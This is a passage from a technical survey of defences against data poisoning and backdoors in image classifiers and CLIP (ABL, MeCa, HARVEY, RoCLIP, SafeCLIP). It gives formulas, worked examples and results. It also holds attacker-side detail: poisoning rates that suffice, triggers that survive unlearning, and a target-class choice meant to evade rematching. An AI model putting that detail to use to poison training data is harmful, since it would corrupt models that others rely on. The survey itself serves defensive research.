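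Choosing the best $\gamma$ for each attack helps only in some cases. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, ABL left Blended at 99.99% on Tiny-ImageNet, and on GTSRB it left Blended at 97.70% and WaNet at 99.92%. They explain that a small $\gamma$ suppresses the backdoor too little and a large one holds back learning on clean images. Li and colleagues had reported that $\gamma$ hardly mattered, but they measured isolation only on BadNet, the easiest case. Retest results also differ. Pu and colleagues got 0.00% for ABL against Blended on Tiny-ImageNet, using a smaller network, a different overlay picture and half the poison. It is therefore hard to predict which attacks ABL will stop.

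### Learning the backdoor on purpose

Both groups later used gradient ascent in the opposite way, raising the loss on clean samples to build a model that retains little besides the backdoor. They then used that model to sort the data.

Pu and colleagues' method, MeCa, is based on the finding that when a small adversarial patch covers part of an image, the model's prediction changes less if the image is poisoned than if it is clean. MeCa takes the images whose predictions change most, treats them as clean, performs gradient ascent on them and trains on the rest. After several rounds, the model recognises the trigger but gets clean images wrong. MeCa then keeps the images that this model misclassifies and trains a new model on them. On CIFAR-10, MeCa reduced average attack success to 0.53%, and clean accuracy was 85.14%, compared with 87.12% without a defence.

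Zhao and Wressnegger's HARVEY reuses local gradient ascent (LGA). It begins with 20 epochs of ordinary training and takes the half of the data that the model fits best. It then trains a fresh reference model for 20 rounds. Each round consists of ten epochs on suspected samples with the LGA loss, followed by one epoch of gradient ascent on the presumed clean samples that the reference model still classifies correctly. HARVEY sets $\gamma$ to only 0.01 so that the model learns the backdoor thoroughly without memorising the few clean images in the suspected set.

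To split the data after each round, HARVEY uses the reverse cross-entropy, which for a sample with label $y$ comes to

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{RCE}} = C\,(1 - p(y\mid x))
$$

where $C$ is a constant. Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a good threshold varies from case to case. This loss always lies between 0 and $C$, and HARVEY splits at the midpoint. The final reference model also wrongly flags many clean images of the target class, so HARVEY uses the reference model from the first round to rescue them. It then trains an ordinary model on everything it judges clean.

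On CIFAR-10, with the same network that Li and colleagues used, HARVEY reduced average attack success to 1.19% and kept clean accuracy at 88.91%, compared with 89.64% without a defense. On Tiny-ImageNet, average attack success was 0.11% and clean accuracy was 57.08%. HARVEY takes nearly twice as long as ordinary training, and about a third of the CIFAR-10 images it discarded were not poisoned.

These results support ABL's first observation more than its second stage. The speed at which a network learns a backdoor helps to identify poison, but ascent seems to do less harm in a model that the developer will discard. However, both methods filter the data, and a little poison gets through. HARVEY found 99.69% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images on average, which would leave about 15 of 5,000. Judging by the results, that number is harmless in a classifier, but it would be more than enough for a targeted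 attack on CLIP.

### When ascent runs too long

In the four-sample example, the poisoned loss rose slowly at first and then quickly. Nothing in the GGA loss would have stopped it, because cross-entropy has no maximum, so a developer has to decide when to end the ascent. *Illuminating the Black Box* (2025) warns that plain gradient ascent on backdoor samples often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses abilities unrelated to the backdoor.

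Some direct evidence comes from CLIP, though it concerns repairing a trained model rather than training one. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) applied gradient ascent to images known to carry the trigger, which removed even BadCLIP, an attack that resists many defences. Continuing the ascent made the results worse. With a reconstructed trigger instead of the real one, ascent often removed the backdoor but substantially reduced clean accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the first steps move the weights in a direction that suppresses the backdoor, while later steps raise the loss in arbitrary ways.

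ABL's low learning rate limits this, and Li and colleagues found that the timing of the switch from LGA mattered fairly little. Isolating at epoch 10, 20, 30 or 40 left BadNet's success rate between 1.12% and 4.05%. But that test varied when isolation happened, so it provides little evidence about how long the ascent can safely last. Both retests ran the ascent for five epochs, whereas Li and colleagues had used 20.

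### Where the trigger points afterwards

Even when attack success falls to zero, the network may still react to the trigger. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, describe trigger shifting, in which gradient ascent moves the trigger's effect from the attacker's class to another wrong one. They credit the discovery to a separate 2026 paper on a steadier form of gradient ascent, and they show how it follows from the cross-entropy loss. Write $z_k$ for the network's score for class $k$, $p_k$ for the resulting probability and $y^*$ for the attacker's class. Then

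$$
\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y^*)
$$

Ascent moves each score along its derivative, so the score for $y^*$ falls and every other score rises in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the network assigns a triggered picture of a dog probabilities of 0.90 for aeroplane ($y^*$), 0.06 for bird, 0.02 for dog and 0.02 for cat. An ascent step of size 1 lowers the aeroplane score by 0.10 and raises the bird score by 0.06 and the dog score by 0.02. Nothing in the loss favours the correct answer, so if "bird" is the runner-up for most triggered pictures, the trigger now makes the network predict "bird".

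The usual attack success rate counts only predictions of the attacker's original class, so by that measure this would be a success for the defence. Chapagain and colleagues instead measure accuracy on triggered inputs with their true labels, and compare it with that of a model retrained on clean data. Their experiments are on text classifiers, and in one case the two measures gave very different results. They used a related unlearning method, negative preference optimisation, which treats the backdoored outputs as behaviour to avoid, on a model that classified film reviews. Afterwards, the model assigned only 5.96% of triggered negative reviews to the attacker's "positive" class, but its accuracy on all triggered reviews was 66.89%, against 78.99% for the retrained model. The two classes were about equal in size, so the model must have labelled more than half of the triggered positive reviews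 as negative.

Li and colleagues reported only clean accuracy and attack success for the original target class, so their results can't rule out a shift of this kind in ABL. They also didn't test other triggers. In image classifiers, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that unlearning with knowledge of the trigger cut that trigger's success to near-random levels, but other patterns, generated by optimisation, still activated the backdoor. A low attack success rate after unlearning is therefore weaker evidence of a clean model than it would be for a model that never learned the backdoor.

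### From labels to captions

ABL relies on features of classifiers that image-text training lacks, most obviously the class label. In a classifier, all the poisoned samples train the model towards one output, and ascent lowers that output's score. CLIP has no such output. Its poisoned pairs may carry hundreds of different captions that name the same class, and ascent on a pair separates one image from one caption while drawing the image towards other captions. In the earlier batch of three, training pulled the cat image towards the banana caption and away from the bus caption. Ascent on the batch loss reverses both, so the cat image moves towards the bus caption. This is trigger shifting again, except that the new destination depends on which other pairs are in the batch.

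The threshold $\gamma$ has the same problem. A classifier's loss on an image depends only on the image, its label and the network, but a pair's contrastive loss also depends on the rest of the batch. The cat image and its correct caption had a loss of 0.07 in the batch of three. Adding one more caption that fits the image equally well, such as "a kitten on a couch", raises the loss to 0.73, though neither the pair nor the model has changed. With $\gamma = 0.5$, LGA would raise the pair's loss in the first batch and lower it in the second. The scale of the loss also depends on batch size. A model that guesses at random has a loss of $\log N$ on a batch of $N$ pairs, which is 1.1 for three pairs and 10.4 for the 32,768 in OpenAI's batches.

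ABL's experiments also used poisoning rates of 1% or more, so the 1% of samples it isolated could all be poisoned. In CC3M, 1% is 30,000 pairs. If an attacker plants 300, the number Carlini and Terzis used to create a working backdoor, at least 99% of the isolated pairs will be clean even if the ranking is perfect, and gradient ascent will be applied almost entirely to clean data. A developer could isolate fewer pairs, but would need a rough estimate of how many are poisoned.

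Despite this, researchers have since adapted ABL to CLIP, and others apply gradient ascent to only parts of an image-text pair. But the early signal is less dependable in CLIP, because poisoned pairs can start out matching worse than clean ones, the reverse of the signal ABL relies on.

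## 2023, pairing images with other captions

ABL fails when poisoned pairs start out matching badly, but a defender can also exploit the mismatch. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman did this with RoCLIP, introduced in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), seven months before they published SafeCLIP. In some epochs, RoCLIP trains each image with the most similar caption from a changing pool instead of its original caption, a step known as rematching. It should match a clean photograph of a dog with another caption about a dog, and a poisoned photograph with a caption for what it actually shows, which is usually not the attacker's class. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman call RoCLIP the first effective defence for CLIP's pre-training, the long initial run on web data.

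### Why poisoned pairs start out far apart

RoCLIP rests on an argument about gradients. Clean pairs from one category resemble each other, so a training step on one dog photograph and its caption also brings other dog photographs closer to other dog captions. The paper argues this in words. In symbols, if $s_i$ is the similarity of pair $i$, $\ell_j$ the loss on pair $j$ and $\eta$ the learning rate, one step changes $s_i$ by roughly

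$$
\Delta s_i \approx -\eta \sum_j \nabla s_i \cdot \nabla \ell_j
$$

where the gradients are taken over the model's weights. Each term is the effect that training on pair $j$ has on pair $i$. For a dog pair, a large dataset contains thousands of other dog pairs whose terms are positive, and the similarity rises quickly. A photograph of a cat with a banana caption gets little such help. The other cat pairs pull the photograph towards cat captions, and the honest banana pairs pull the caption towards pictures of bananas.

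But poisoned pairs also resemble each other. If an attacker plants 50 copies of one image with 50 captions for the same class, those 50 gradients point in much the same direction. The argument therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind there are, and it implies only that the model learns poisoned pairs later than clean ones. The delay may also be short. As clean pairs become well matched, their gradients shrink, while a mismatched pair keeps a large one, as the cat and the banana caption did in the earlier batch of three. This could explain why Yang and colleagues found that a single epoch can make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable, though nobody has shown that it does.

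The RoCLIP paper's direct evidence is a run with only one attacked image, a deer photograph that appeared 15 times with captions about trucks. RoCLIP matched most clean images with captions from their own category throughout training, and matched the deer with captions from categories other than trucks. Huang and colleagues later found that, in CLIP models that had already learned a backdoor, poisoned images had much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones. They measured how far each image's vector was from its $k$-th nearest neighbour and compared this with the same distance for the neighbours themselves. An image at 0.6 whose neighbours are all at 0.3 scores 2, which marks it as an outlier. Their finding supports the idea that poisoned images sit apart from natural groups, but doesn't show what happens early in training.

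### The reverse of ABL's signal

In the classifiers that ABL protects, poisoned samples have unusually low loss after an epoch or two. In CLIP, if the gradient argument is right, poisoned pairs have low similarity and therefore high loss at the corresponding stage. Both differences arise during training. Before training, the loss is about 2.3 on every image for a classifier with ten classes, and about 6.2 on every pair for a CLIP model with a batch of 512.

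The poisoning rate is one possible explanation. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 in most tests, or about 13 triggered images in a batch of 128. RoCLIP's main backdoor experiment used 150 poisoned pairs in a million, so a triggered image appears about once in 13 batches of 512. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers at rates of 1%, 5% and 10% with the BadNet patch, and the loss on poisoned images fell faster at the higher rates. A model should therefore take longer to learn a trigger that rarely appears in its training data.

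Changing the training objective can also remove most of ABL's signal, even at a fixed poisoning rate. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), by Li, Pang and colleagues, a different group from ABL's, compared classifiers with contrastive models that learn from images alone. The researchers poisoned 1% of the data for both, and for most triggers they altered only images of the target class, so the classifier's labels stayed correct. In the classifiers, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. In the contrastive models, it fell at about the same pace on both, although the attack still worked, reaching 98.3% success on CIFAR-10 with one contrastive method, SimCLR.

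It wasn't enough to reverse the signal, though. These models learn by matching two altered copies of the same image, so they have no captions that could be false. The high early loss in CLIP most plausibly comes from the false captions, combined with a poisoning rate too low for the model to learn the trigger quickly, but this is inferred from separate experiments. False labels alone can't explain it, because most of the attacks on ABL's classifiers also used them and the network still learned the poisoned images first. Classifiers may also learn poisoned images faster because those images share a single target label, while CLIP's poisoned pairs have no such shared output.

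The contrast isn't absolute either. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences for classifiers, found cases with BadNet in which the loss on poisoned images was not lower than on clean ones. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which networks were more accurate on clean samples than on poisoned ones early in training, but note that it covered only simple BadNet attacks. RoCLIP's experiments stop at a poisoning rate of 1%, so they don't test whether heavier poisoning would restore ABL's signal in CLIP. Huang and colleagues found that, at the low poisoning rates usual for CLIP, even simple outlier detection can identify poisoned images better than ABL's ranking by loss.

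### The algorithm

RoCLIP begins with a pool of caption vectors chosen at random. The main experiments used a pool of 2% of the dataset, which is 20,000 captions for a million pairs. Training then goes through each batch as follows:

1. Alter every image and caption. For images, RoCLIP uses random crops, horizontal flips, colour changes, conversion to greyscale and blurring. For captions, it replaces words with synonyms, swaps words or deletes them.
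2. In an ordinary epoch, train on the altered pairs with the usual CLIP loss.
3. In every $K$-th epoch, find the pool caption nearest to each image and train on those new pairs instead.
4. After matching, add the batch's own captions to the pool and discard the same number of the oldest ones.

Write $\bar z_j^I$ for the vector of altered image $j$ and $\mathcal{P}$ for the pool. The match is

$$
z_{nn(j)}^T = \underset{z \in \mathcal{P}}{\arg\min}\; \lVert \bar z_j^I - z \rVert_2
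$$

Both vectors have length one, so the squared distance is $2 - 2s$, and the nearest caption is also the one with the highest similarity $s$. The rematching loss has the same form as CLIP's, with the matched captions in place of the originals:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{RoCLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle \bar z_j^I,\, z_{nn(j)}^T\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\langle \bar z_j^I,\, z_{nn(k)}^T\rangle/\tau}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle \bar z_k^I,\, z_{nn(k)}^T\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\langle \bar z_j^I,\, z_{nn(k)}^T\rangle/\tau}}
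$$

For each image, the captions matched to the other images in the batch count as wrong. Two photographs of dogs can match the same caption, which then counts as both right and wrong for each. The model can't give that caption a probability above one half for either image, and part of the loss pushes each image away from the caption it matched.

With batches of 512, the whole pool is replaced every 39 batches, or about 50 times per epoch. A caption enters the pool only after its image has been matched, and it leaves long before that image appears again. An image is therefore almost never paired with its own caption during a rematching epoch, whether the original pair is clean or poisoned.

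The main experiments used $K=3$, so 8 of the 24 epochs used rematched captions and 16 used the original ones. The epochs with original captions are included for accuracy, because matches are unreliable while the model is still poor at comparing images with text.

### Two images and a pool of four captions

Take vectors with only two coordinates and a pool of four captions:

- "a kitten asleep on a chair": (0.96, 0.28)
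- "a dog on the grass": (0.80, 0.60)
- "a bunch of bananas": (0.00, 1.00)
- "a bus at a stop": (−0.80, 0.60)

The clean image, at (−0.96, 0.28), is a photograph of a bus with its original caption, "the last bus home in heavy rain". The poisoned image, at (1.00, 0.00), is a photograph of a cat with the attacker's caption, "a photo of a banana". In the last column, the cat photograph has moved to (0.28, 0.96), where it might end up if ordinary training pulled it most of the way towards banana captions.

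| Caption in the pool | Similarity to clean bus photo | Similarity to poisoned cat photo | Similarity to cat photo after drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a kitten asleep on a chair" | −0.84 | **0.96** | 0.54 |
| "a dog on the grass" | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "a bunch of bananas" | 0.28 | 0.00 | **0.96** |
| "a bus at a stop" | **0.94** | −0.80 | 0.35 |

The bus photograph matches "a bus at a stop", which keeps the category but omits the rain and the time of day. The cat photograph matches the kitten caption, so its loss doesn't include "a photo of a banana". Training on this pair moves the cat photograph back towards captions about cats, which undoes some of the damage from the ordinary epochs.

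After the drift, rematching pairs the cat photograph with the banana caption, which strengthens the attack. The match switches from the dog caption to the banana caption when the image has turned about 63 degrees from its starting point, halfway between the two captions. The dog caption is also wrong, but it doesn't help the attacker. Rematching therefore helps against the attack only while the image is still nearer to captions outside the attacker's class.

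### Attack success and accuracy

In the main experiments, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on a million pairs drawn at random from CC3M. For the targeted attack, they chose 16 images, assigned each a random ImageNet class, and gave each 50 false captions. They attacked all 16 in a single training run, because training 32 separate models, as Carlini and Terzis did, would have taken 3,200 GPU hours. For the backdoor, they put a 16-by-16-pixel patch on 150 images and tested the backdoor on 300 patched images from ImageNet.

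With ordinary CLIP training, the targeted attack succeeded on 93.75% of the images and the backdoor attack on 78%. RoCLIP cut these rates to 12.5% and 0%. There were 16 target images, so the targeted attack succeeded on two of them with RoCLIP, compared with 15 under ordinary training.

The paper measures accuracy on ten image datasets with zero-shot classification, which uses both encoders, and with a linear probe, which uses only the image encoder. The probe is a simple classifier fitted to the image encoder's vectors with labelled images, so it doesn't rely on matching images to captions. The table shows five of the datasets and the mean of all ten.

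| Test | Zero-shot, CLIP | Zero-shot, RoCLIP | Linear probe, CLIP | Linear probe, RoCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.6% | 6.63% | 22.2% | 24.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 30.14% | 70.5% | 78.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.3% | 9.52% | 45.8% | 57.82% |
| Caltech101 | 34.9% | 30.38% | 70.4% | 72.15% |
| Food101 | 7.1% | 6.34% | 44.9% | 54.05% |
| Mean of ten | 10.35% | 9.29% | 48.75% | 54.68% |

RoCLIP's mean zero-shot accuracy is one percentage point below CLIP's, which the RoCLIP paper describes as on a par. But CLIP's mean is low enough that one point is a tenth of it, and on ImageNet RoCLIP's accuracy is almost a third lower than CLIP's. Linear-probe accuracy rose on nine of the ten datasets. The paper reports a rise on all ten, but accuracy on Flowers102 fell from 99.5% to 99.22%.

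Against stronger targeted attacks, the researchers rematched every second epoch instead of every third. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time at poisoning rates of 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.5%, and 12.5% of the time at a rate of 1%, compared with 100% at all four rates under ordinary CLIP training. Rematching this often also reduced accuracy much more. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 35.0% to 21.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.9% to 17.0% on Caltech101, halved on Food101, and stayed at 7.3% on CIFAR-100. Linear-probe accuracy held up on three of those four datasets but fell by more than ten points on Caltech101. When Yang and colleagues later tested this setting on all of CC3M, average zero-shot accuracy dropped by nearly ten points.

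### What the pool adds to augmentation

RoCLIP changes both the captions and the augmentation of images and text. A smaller experiment separated the effects of these two changes, using 100,000 pairs with 15 poisoned pairs for the targeted attack and 90 for the backdoor attack.

| Training | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | Linear probe, CIFAR-100 | Targeted attack success | Backdoor attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
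| Ordinary CLIP | 62.1% | 37.4% | 75% | 42.3% |
| Augmentation only | 72.9% | 48.4% | 12.5% | 0.33% |
| Pool only | 60.1% | 36.5% | 0% | 0.67% |
| Pool and augmentation | 67.1% | 39.6% | 0% | 0% |

Augmentation alone stopped nearly all of the backdoor attacks and most of the targeted ones, and it gave the most accurate model. Adding the pool stopped the rest but lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.8 on CIFAR-100. So the gains in linear-probe accuracy in the main experiments come from augmentation, and rematching reduces them. Huang and colleagues group RoCLIP with defences that rely on heavy augmentation, which fits these results. However, this experiment used little poison, so it doesn't show how well augmentation alone would work against thousands of false pairs.

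It isn't certain why augmentation works so well. A random crop can remove a patch from the corner of an image, and blurring or greyscale can change how it looks. Deleting a word from "a photo of a banana" will sometimes delete "banana". Each pass then gives the model a slightly different false pair, which should make the association harder to learn.

Both attacks had a success rate of 0% whether the pool held 256, 2,048 or 21,845 captions. Accuracy improved with pool size, from 64.5% to 67.1% and 67.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.9% to 39.6% and 41.1% on CIFAR-100. A larger pool makes it more likely that a clean image will be matched with a caption that fits. Training took about 6% longer than ordinary CLIP whatever the pool size, mostly because of the augmentation.

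The researchers tested three other backdoors on the same 100,000 pairs. RoCLIP reduced attack success from 28% to 0.33% for Blended, from 43.4% to 0.67% for WaNet and from 97.3% to 0% for the label-consistent attack. The gradient argument doesn't explain the label-consistent result, because the captions in that attack are correct. Rematching would probably give the image another caption from the same class, so the trigger would stay linked to that class. Augmentation may have defeated this attack instead, but the experiment that tests augmentation separately from the pool covers only the patch backdoor and the targeted attack.

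### The cost of an approximate caption

A web caption often describes more than the main object. If an image of a brown dog jumping for a ball on a beach gets the caption "a dog on the grass", the model still learns "dog" but also learns to associate the beach with "grass". ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a model that learns mostly from general captions will have trouble naming the right breed. This fits the main results, where zero-shot ImageNet accuracy fell while linear-probe accuracy rose. The image encoder still learned useful features, but the model became worse at connecting them with particular words. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

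Matching errors can also reinforce themselves, because the model trains on captions it chose itself. If it confuses wolves with dogs, it will pair photographs of wolves with dog captions and move their embeddings closer together. It trains on the correct captions only in ordinary epochs, so rematching more often lowers accuracy more, and RoCLIP can't rematch in every epoch. A later method, OTCCLIP, is designed to find better matches by comparing parts of an image with individual words.

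### When the original captions return

At $K=3$, the model still trains on the attacker's pairs in two thirds of the epochs, protected only by augmentation. In the published algorithm, the first two epochs are ordinary and rematching begins in the third. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman justify the ordinary epochs by saying that a model has to train on poisoned pairs consistently for the attack to succeed. But in the SafeCLIP paper, the same three researchers write that training on the poisoned pairs once can be enough. Both claims can be true under different conditions, since an attack with more poisoned pairs needs fewer passes and augmentation slows the learning. RoCLIP's results suggest that some poison gets through, because two of the 16 targeted attacks succeeded at $K=3$ with just 50 false captions per image.

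Whether the pool contains the attacker's captions matters less. A pool of 2% will hold on average one of an attacker's 50 captions at any moment, or about 200 if the attacker plants 10,000. It will usually also hold honest captions for the target class. If the cat photograph is close enough to match "a bunch of bananas", that honest caption does as much harm as a planted one. The defence therefore relies on the image staying closer to captions for its true content, and the ordinary epochs work against that.

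An attacker who knows about RoCLIP could choose a target class that already looks like the image, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat, so that the poisoning has to change the model's representation of the image less. The researchers tried 15 poisoned pairs drawn from eight similar categories, including cats, dogs, footballs and basketballs, and report that the defence still worked. Choosing similar classes also limits what the attacker can achieve, since making a model mistake a cat for a dog is less useful than making it mistake a cat for any class the attacker wants.

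Training time is a more serious limitation of RoCLIP. The researchers stopped after 24 epochs partly because longer training made the model easier to poison. In their SafeCLIP experiments, Yang and colleagues also trained RoCLIP for only 24 epochs, but trained the other models for 48. A defence that repeatedly exposes the model to every poisoned pair may only delay the attack. SafeCLIP instead tries to identify suspect pairs before ordinary image-text training begins and to keep most of them out of it.

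## 2023 to 2024, training in stages by estimated risk

SafeCLIP applies the image-text loss to a pair only after other evidence suggests that the image and caption belong together. Until then, the model learns from the image and the caption separately. Yang and colleagues posted the method as a preprint in October 2023. A revised version, subtitled *Pre-training CLIP against Targeted Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. The two versions use different methods to choose the first trusted pairs and report very different results for RoCLIP.

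### Learning without trusting the captions

SafeCLIP starts with the same kind of unimodal contrastive loss as CleanCLIP, which pulls together two altered copies of one image or one caption. Over time, photographs of cats move near each other, and so do captions about bananas. A false caption does no harm at this stage because the loss never compares an image with its caption.

This training also makes the attack harder. It places the cat photograph from the earlier example near other cat images and its banana caption near other captions about bananas, so later image-text training has to move the two further to bring them together.

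But poisoned images also resemble each other, so they can form a tight cluster of their own away from the cats. To counter this, SafeCLIP keeps a pool of recent image vectors and another of caption vectors. It replaces one of the two altered copies with its nearest neighbour in the pool:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}} = -\log\frac{e^{\langle \mathrm{NN}(z_i,\mathcal{P}),\, z_i^{+}\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\langle \mathrm{NN}(z_i,\mathcal{P}),\, z_k^{+}\rangle/\tau}}
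$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i^+$ are the vectors of the two copies, and $\mathrm{NN}(z_i,\mathcal{P})$ is the vector in pool $\mathcal{P}$ closest to $z_i$. The cat photograph now moves towards another cat photograph instead of only towards a copy of itself. RoCLIP also uses a pool, but it matches images with captions, while this method matches images with images and captions with captions. This presumably works only while the pool rarely contains another copy of the same poisoned picture.

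### The stages

The ICML version trains a model as follows:

1. Train the image encoder and the text encoder separately for five epochs with the unimodal loss.
2. Train on all pairs for one epoch with the ordinary CLIP loss, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate (0.000005 instead of 0.0005).
3. Compute the similarity of every image to its own caption and fit a Gaussian mixture to the results. Pairs that pass a threshold form the safe set, and the rest form the risky set.
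4. Train for one epoch with the CLIP loss on the safe set and the unimodal loss on the risky set.
5. Rank the pairs again, enlarge the safe set by 1% of the dataset, and return to step 4.

The second step exposes the model to the poison, but it is needed because the first step does not align the image and text encoders. The embeddings of a cat photograph and a cat caption may still point in unrelated directions, so their similarity carries no information. One pass over the data aligns the encoders. Almost all pairs are clean and move the encoders in consistent directions, while the low learning rate limits how far the embeddings of any one poisoned pair can move. Because this pass trains on the captions, the basis for judging a pair safe is only partly independent of them.

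In the third step, a Gaussian mixture describes the spread of similarities as the sum of two bell curves, one for well-matched pairs and one for badly matched ones. Write $\pi_h, \mu_h, \sigma_h$ for the weight, mean and width of the higher curve, and $\pi_l, \mu_l, \sigma_l$ for those of the lower one. With $\mathcal{N}$ for the height of a bell curve, the probability that a pair with similarity $s$ belongs to the higher curve is

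$$
p(s) = \frac{\pi_h\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_h,\sigma_h^2)}{\pi_h\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_h,\sigma_h^2)+\pi_l\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_l,\sigma_l^2)}
$$

SafeCLIP treats this as the probability that the pair is clean and puts the pair in the safe set if $p > 0.9$. The preprint had no mixture and took the 15% of pairs with the highest similarity. With the mixture, the size of the first safe set depends on the data. It was 17.8% of the pairs in CC3M and 7.2% in Visual Genome, a dataset of images with descriptions of their parts.

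The loss in the fourth step is a plain sum:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeCLIP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{risky}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}})
$$

SafeCLIP applies the CLIP term to augmented copies of the safe pairs, using much the same augmentation as RoCLIP. A poisoned pair in the risky set still contributes its image and its caption to training, but the loss never links them. Huang and colleagues describe SafeCLIP as a detector and a robust training method. The two depend on each other throughout, since each epoch of training changes the similarities that the next split uses.

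### Six pairs and two splits

Suppose the mixture has two curves of equal weight and width 0.1, with means of 0.50 and 0.25. The formula then simplifies to $p = 1/(1+e^{-(25s-9.375)})$, which passes 0.9 at a similarity of about 0.46. The similarities below are invented.

| Image and caption | Similarity after warm-up | $p$ | First set | Similarity later | Later set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, "a dog running on a beach" | 0.58 | 0.99 | safe | 0.66 | safe |
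| Bus, "a red bus in the street" | 0.52 | 0.97 | safe | 0.63 | safe |
| Fruit stall, "bananas for sale" | 0.47 | 0.91 | safe | 0.60 | safe |
| Jellyfish, "moon jelly at feeding time" | 0.44 | 0.84 | risky | 0.48 | safe |
| Child on a porch, "the day we moved in" | 0.28 | 0.09 | risky | 0.31 | risky |
| Cat, "a photo of a banana" (poisoned) | 0.12 | 0.002 | risky | 0.10 | risky |

The jellyfish pair is clean, but its caption uses an unusual phrase, and it narrowly misses the first safe set. Training on other pairs improves both encoders, which raises the similarity between the jellyfish image and its caption. The pair enters when the safe set has room for a fourth pair. If each row stands for a sixth of a dataset, that takes 17 epochs, since the set grows by 1% of the dataset per epoch.

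SafeCLIP applies the 0.9 threshold only once. After that, it keeps adding pairs to the safe set by rank, whatever their probabilities, which is how the jellyfish pair gets in. If training went on long enough, the porch pair would enter next, and then the poisoned pair. The defence therefore depends on stopping while the worst-matched pairs are still outside the safe set. On CC3M, the safe set grows from 17.8% to about 60% of the data over roughly 42 epochs.

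### Attack success

The preprint tested SafeCLIP only on CC1M, a random million pairs from CC3M. The ICML version added the full CC3M, Visual Genome and MSCOCO, a set of about 80,000 everyday photographs with captions. Yang and colleagues attacked 16 images in the targeted test. They used a poisoning rate of 0.05% for the targeted and BadNet attacks, and 0.15% for Blended, WaNet and the label-consistent attack, which otherwise failed to poison CLIP. They kept SafeCLIP's settings the same throughout.

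| Dataset and training | Targeted | BadNet | Label-consistent | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, CLIP | 93.75% | 100% | 58.3% | 100% | 96% |
| CC3M, RoCLIP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CC3M, SafeCLIP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| MSCOCO, CLIP | 62.5% | 31.0% | 71.6% | 95.3% | 7.6% |
| MSCOCO, RoCLIP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| MSCOCO, SafeCLIP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Visual Genome, CLIP | 62.5% | 1.3% | 28.6% | 90.3% | 18.6% |
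| Visual Genome, RoCLIP | 37.5% | 0% | 0% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Visual Genome, SafeCLIP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

On CC1M, both defences reduced the success rate of all five attacks to 0%. Some other 0% results are weak evidence for the defences, because BadNet on Visual Genome hardly worked even without one. The targeted results also rest on few attempts. Zero successes in 16 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence. Pooling the 64 attempts across the four datasets lowers that limit to about 5%, if the attempts are independent.

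In the final ICML version, RoCLIP resisted attacks almost as well as SafeCLIP, so SafeCLIP's advantage was mostly accuracy. RoCLIP did much worse in the preprint. With 100 false captions per image, the targeted attack succeeded 93.75% of the time against both RoCLIP and ordinary CLIP, and with 500 captions it succeeded 75% of the time against RoCLIP. According to the preprint, RoCLIP failed above a poisoning rate of 0.0015%. The most likely reason for the change is that RoCLIP rematched captions in every second epoch in the ICML experiments, the stronger setting from the RoCLIP paper.

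The preprint also reports results from using CleanCLIP's two losses on all the poisoned data from the start. The targeted attack succeeded at least 87.5% of the time, and the success rate of a backdoor attack with 200 poisoned pairs rose from 54.33% to 66.67%. SafeCLIP uses the same kinds of loss, so its protection must come largely from the order of training and the choice of pairs for each loss.

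### Accuracy against plain CLIP and RoCLIP

The next table gives clean accuracy for models trained on CC3M. The means cover ten test datasets.

| Test | Zero-shot, CLIP | Zero-shot, RoCLIP | Zero-shot, SafeCLIP | Linear probe, CLIP | Linear probe, RoCLIP | Linear probe, SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 19.4% | 5.8% | 18.2% | 33.2% | 21.8% | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2% | 24.2% | 54.7% | 77.8% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
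| CIFAR-100 | 18.9% | 6.3% | 22.6% | 54.7% | 45.9% | 54.2% |
| Caltech101 | 50.8% | 21.9% | 54.4% | 80.2% | 66.5% | 81.1% |
| Food101 | 13.0% | 5.5% | 11.1% | 54.8% | 47.9% | 53.3% |
| Mean of ten | 17.6% | 7.9% | 18.6% | 56.5% | 48.2% | 57.0% |

SafeCLIP matches plain CLIP on average and beats RoCLIP by more than ten points in zero-shot classification. RoCLIP was trained for half as many epochs, which may explain some of the gap, but frequent rematching had already greatly reduced its accuracy in its own paper.

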